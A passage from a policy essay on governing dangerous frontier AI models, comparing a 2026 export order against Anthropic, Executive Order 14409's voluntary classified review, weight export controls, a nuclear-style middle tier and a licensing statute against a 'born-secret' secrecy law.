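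The political terms probably mattered more. Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It also offered officials earlier access to new models and computing power for tests. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, without stating any criteria or offering a hearing or appeal.

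Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would have scored low on added capability. A born-secret law that allowed a filtered public service would need a similar scale, so that a single bad answer about chemistry would not automatically close the service.

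Allies did not regain full access. In early July the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it had a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)). In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not publicly explain why, but export controls on the earlier models had ended two months before, so its reasons may have been commercial or political.

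### Sorting users by nationality

The June order is good evidence that a nationality rule works badly at short notice. The order was about foreigners, but it led to a shutdown for Americans. It also barred some of the engineers who could have repaired the fault. Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks later suggests that officials had noticed the problem.

With several months' warning, a developer could check the passports of its direct customers. Checking people who reach a model through another company's product would be harder, because the developer would have to rely on thousands of businesses to check their own users. A list of approved organisations was much quicker to set up. A rule that let only cleared customers use a model would work more like that list than like the original order.

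The episode can't show how permanent secrecy would work. Anthropic did not have to move its weights to a guarded site or get clearances for its engineers, and it kept selling its other models. Customers had reason to wait because both sides wanted a quick settlement, but a customer that put up with eighteen days without Fable might have left after six months.

Cyber capability is also a poor proxy for weapons capability. Withholding a model that finds vulnerabilities harms defenders immediately, whereas very few customers would miss a model's help with nerve agents.

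### Would only a few models be covered?

The economic objection is that controls deprive companies of the revenue they need to develop the next model, and drive customers to foreign suppliers. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that this happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Foreign buyers accepted inferior products from foreign companies, which then had a reason to improve them. But Reinsch rejects the opposite policy of selling as widely as possible, because some of the technology always reaches hostile states. He admits he has no good solution.

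*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that AI shows the same pattern. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The paper also reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, in late 2024, and for about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

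This evidence is weaker than they suggest. Training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai can have changed only the timing of its release and its advertising. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must also have come before June, and low prices are a more likely cause. The European Commission published its own plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The shutdown gave customers another reason to switch, which some were already doing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes the more careful claim that restrictions may push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

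The loss of medical and scientific uses is a more serious problem for a law on weapons capability. Knowledge of how a virus infects cells helps people design vaccines as well as weapons, and a filter that stops a novice will sometimes stop a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's new classifier similarly blocked some programmers doing legitimate work. Vetted access for hospitals and research institutes would reduce the loss, but small laboratories and foreign ones would probably get it last.

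The law would cover only a few models, but they would include some of the most capable and valuable ones. If the threshold were serious help to novices, the law would already cover Mythos 5.1, by Anthropic's own assessment. A threshold based on help to state programmes would cover fewer models, and each for only a limited time if officials declassified weights once equivalent models were public. However, the law would still restrict a model while nobody else had an equivalent, which is when its developer could charge the most for it.

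The reply is therefore convincing only if the law lets companies sell something in the meantime. A company could keep most of its ordinary customers by selling a filtered service or a reasonably good weaker model. If a leading developer could sell neither, even a law that covered one model at a time could cost it a large part of its income.

Sudden interruptions would add to the cost. Spencer Fane advises customers to write contracts that provide for a substitute if the government withdraws a model, since ordinary clauses on outages don't fit an eighteen-day ban. A born-secret law could cause the same kind of interruption if a test showed that a model already on sale was secret. Congress could limit the damage by letting the filtered service continue for a fixed period while cleared testers checked the finding, unless there was evidence that someone was stealing the weights or getting weapons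 help through the service.

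## Could lighter controls do the same work?

A law that interrupts sales and keeps foreign engineers away from a model's weights is hard to justify if a milder one would protect the weights equally well. In 2026 officials tried milder methods. They asked developers to submit new models for review and used export law against Anthropic when a model it released alarmed them. Nuclear law also has a tier of protection below secrecy, and Congress could pass an ordinary licensing statute. These options differ in what triggers them, whom they bind, what they protect and who can challenge them.

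### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others.

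Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they can help officials choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights for anyone, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision could not rely on the order in court.

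The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a virus would fall below the threshold if it was poor at finding software flaws. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains why cyber capability is easier to test. A software vulnerability either exists or doesn't, and the model either exploits it or fails, but experts disagree about how to tell whether a model could help build a biological weapon. An agency therefore could not simply extend the NSA's method to biology.

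The order makes the test secret but not the model. A developer whose model crosses the threshold still owns unclassified weights, and the order does not require it to guard them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

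### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting.

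Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. "National security risks" might include help with weapons, in which case the framework goes further than the order's cyber benchmark. During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that volunteers accepts storage rules like those of a born-secret law for a month, though without the clearances. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so the review would not protect a half-trained model from theft.

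The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to include them later. Their exclusion is the largest gap for weapons uplift, because nobody can recall published weights. The framework doesn't reach Chinese laboratories either. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this. An American secrecy law would not reach those laboratories either, so this gap is no reason to prefer one.

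CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House was still withholding the text on 10 September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Conner found it still unpublished on 13 October, and no public version appears to have followed by early December. Mitchell reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told her that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, since knowing who reviews a model and how a developer can object would hardly help a hostile state.

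### Is the review really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that several separate steps add up to a licence. Ten days after the President signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. Any developer that had seen Anthropic lose two products would think carefully before refusing such a request.

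Conner argues that without published rules, officials could approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's, or give one political party early access and not the other. He does not report that either has happened. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what developers had to do to comply.

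The law firm WilmerHale reads the order more literally in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), stressing that the scheme relies on incentives and does not make release depend on official approval. There are good reasons to keep it voluntary. A company that agrees to a review has little ground for a First Amendment claim, and officials can revise a voluntary test as models change without months of rulemaking. Speed also mattered to the White House. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew an earlier draft with a 90-day review hours before he was due to sign it in May, over concern that it would slow American companies competing with China.

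Some opponents of licensing disliked the June export order even more. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* had warned against a formal licence modelled on drug approval, and expressed the fear that the export order was the start of something far worse.

The evidence that the review is coercive comes mainly from one summer and two companies, though the reported pause in cryptography research at the NSA's request fits the same pattern. The scheme is inadequate for weapons uplift whether or not the review is coercive. If WilmerHale is right, a developer can lawfully skip the review and publish its weights. If Conner is right, officials can probably stop that developer, but through pressure that no court has reviewed and the next administration may not want to apply.

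### Export controls on weights

The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list in January 2025, in its last week in office. It did so through the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so its scope would have shrunk as open models improved.

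Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule burdensome and said it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Those complaints were mostly about chips, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether controls on weights would have worked. Rozenshtein notes that the June 2026 order was the first time officials enforced export controls on access to a model.

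Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far less well on intangible goods, such as software and data, than on physical ones. The record of encryption supports him. However, encryption developers wanted to distribute their software, whereas a company with closed weights wants to keep them private. A rule against sending the weights abroad mostly requires the company to do what it would do anyway. Sherman's argument is stronger if the company's interests change or someone else gets the file. A spy would ignore the licensing rules, and customs officers can't find a file that leaves over the internet.

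Export law also does little to prevent deliberate publication. As the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order notes, the export regulations exempt published software. A developer might therefore avoid the controls by publishing its weights, even though this would make them available to the foreign governments the controls were meant to exclude. A born-secret law would forbid that release.

A company has few ways to challenge an export order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company generally cannot challenge an order as arbitrary. It has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the customer who sued over the June order relied on the major questions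 doctrine, which had been central to the Supreme Court's February decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

### Protected but not classified

The Atomic Energy Act has a middle category for information that is not classified but that officials still want to keep from the public. Congress created this category, called unclassified controlled nuclear information, in 1981 by adding section 148. It covers the design of plants that make nuclear material for weapons, the security measures at those plants, and some declassified weapon-design information. The Energy Secretary may restrict such information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal production of a nuclear weapon, or of theft or sabotage. The Secretary must also use the minimum restrictions needed.

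People who need this information for authorised work can see it without a security clearance. They can keep it in a locked desk drawer and send it by first-class post. Disclosing it without permission can lead to a fine, and doing so wilfully is a crime. A court can review the department's decision to apply the category, and the department must report quarterly on how it has used the power.

As it stands, the category could not cover model weights, because it concerns the government's own nuclear defence programmes. The department's rules also limit it to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A closely related category does bind private companies. Under section 147, which Congress added in 1980, nuclear plant operators must protect detailed information about plant security. Their staff need a background check, including fingerprints, but not a Q or L clearance.

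A new statute could combine the two for models that give serious help to novices but not to state weapons programmes. Foreign engineers could keep their jobs after a background check, and the company would not need a facility clearance. Locking up documents does not stop a state's hackers, so the law would also have to set technical standards such as those in RAND's SL3. The category might be even more useful for documents related to a model. Records of dangerous tests, methods for getting round safeguards and plans of a data centre's defences all need protection, but engineers without clearances have to read them quickly to fix a fault.

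A middle tier would still raise First Amendment problems. A ban on publishing private information is a prior restraint even if the information is unclassified, and the government might find that ban harder to defend, since a judge could ask why officials had not classified something so dangerous.

### A public licensing law

Congress could instead set the rules openly and make compliance compulsory. Rasser, an executive at the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a statutory agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside experts checking its findings. In an emergency, the agency could review a specific threat within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and companies could go to court.

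The agency would also have options between approving a model and withdrawing it. It could require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, narrower access and better logs for moderate uplift, and temporary restrictions for a dangerous capability with weak safeguards. Rasser argues that officials lacked these options in June.

The plan depends on expertise that the government has barely begun to fund. Rasser would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by his count has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. He defends the 72-hour limit on the grounds that the agency would be checking one claim about a model it had already tested. That is more plausible for a software exploit than for biology, where testers may have to watch people work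 with the model for weeks, so a temporary order would often rest on incomplete evidence.

A licence that governed only release would not protect the weights from theft before then, so Congress would have to add security standards that applied from the start of a large training run. The Federal Select Agent Program is a precedent. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must register, follow security rules and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks each person with access against a list of disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction. Most foreign scientists can pass, so a similar check would let an AI company keep much of its research staff. But the check is much shallower than a Q investigation and would be less likely to expose someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

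### What secrecy would add

| Control | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What it protects | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-secret law for weights | The model's weapons capability, from creation | Anyone who holds a copy | Weights, copies and dangerous outputs | The developer, partly against secret evidence |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber threshold | Nobody, unless a developer volunteers | The model during a review of up to 30 days | Nobody, under the order itself |
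| Export controls | A listing or an is-informed letter | Anyone transferring the item abroad or to a foreign person | Unpublished weights | The company, on narrow grounds |
| Middle tier, adapted from nuclear law | An official finding of significant harm | Companies and staff with authorised access | Weights and sensitive documents | Anyone the law lets into court |
| Public licensing law | A test or size threshold set in advance | Developers | Weights, if it includes security standards, and release | The developer, in court |

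A born-secret law would apply before any official had acted. If an engineer gave the weights to a friend after the dangerous ability appeared but before anyone tested for it, the friend's copy would already be secret. A licensing law could provide much of the same protection by imposing security duties from the first day of training, and stealing a company's trade secrets is already a federal crime. Licensing would do less about a small developer whose model fell below the threshold but turned out to be dangerous. Even in that case, the born-secret law's earlier start would help only a little if the law punished nobody before officials had given notice.

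A born-secret law would also forbid anyone who knew what the weights were from passing them on, however they got them. A licence binds the company that holds it, and trade-secret law protects an owner who wants protection, so neither reliably covers creditors who find the weights on a bankrupt start-up's server or a stranger who fine-tunes a leaked copy. The ban would matter while a few people had copies, but hardly at all after thousands had downloaded the model.

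The most useful addition against foreign intelligence services would be a legal bar on access to the weights by anyone the government has not investigated. Congress could put the same bar in a licensing law, but that would adopt the most burdensome part of secrecy, including the exclusion of foreign staff. That burden is easier to justify for an unpublished model that could advance a state's weapons programme than for one that mainly helps novices.
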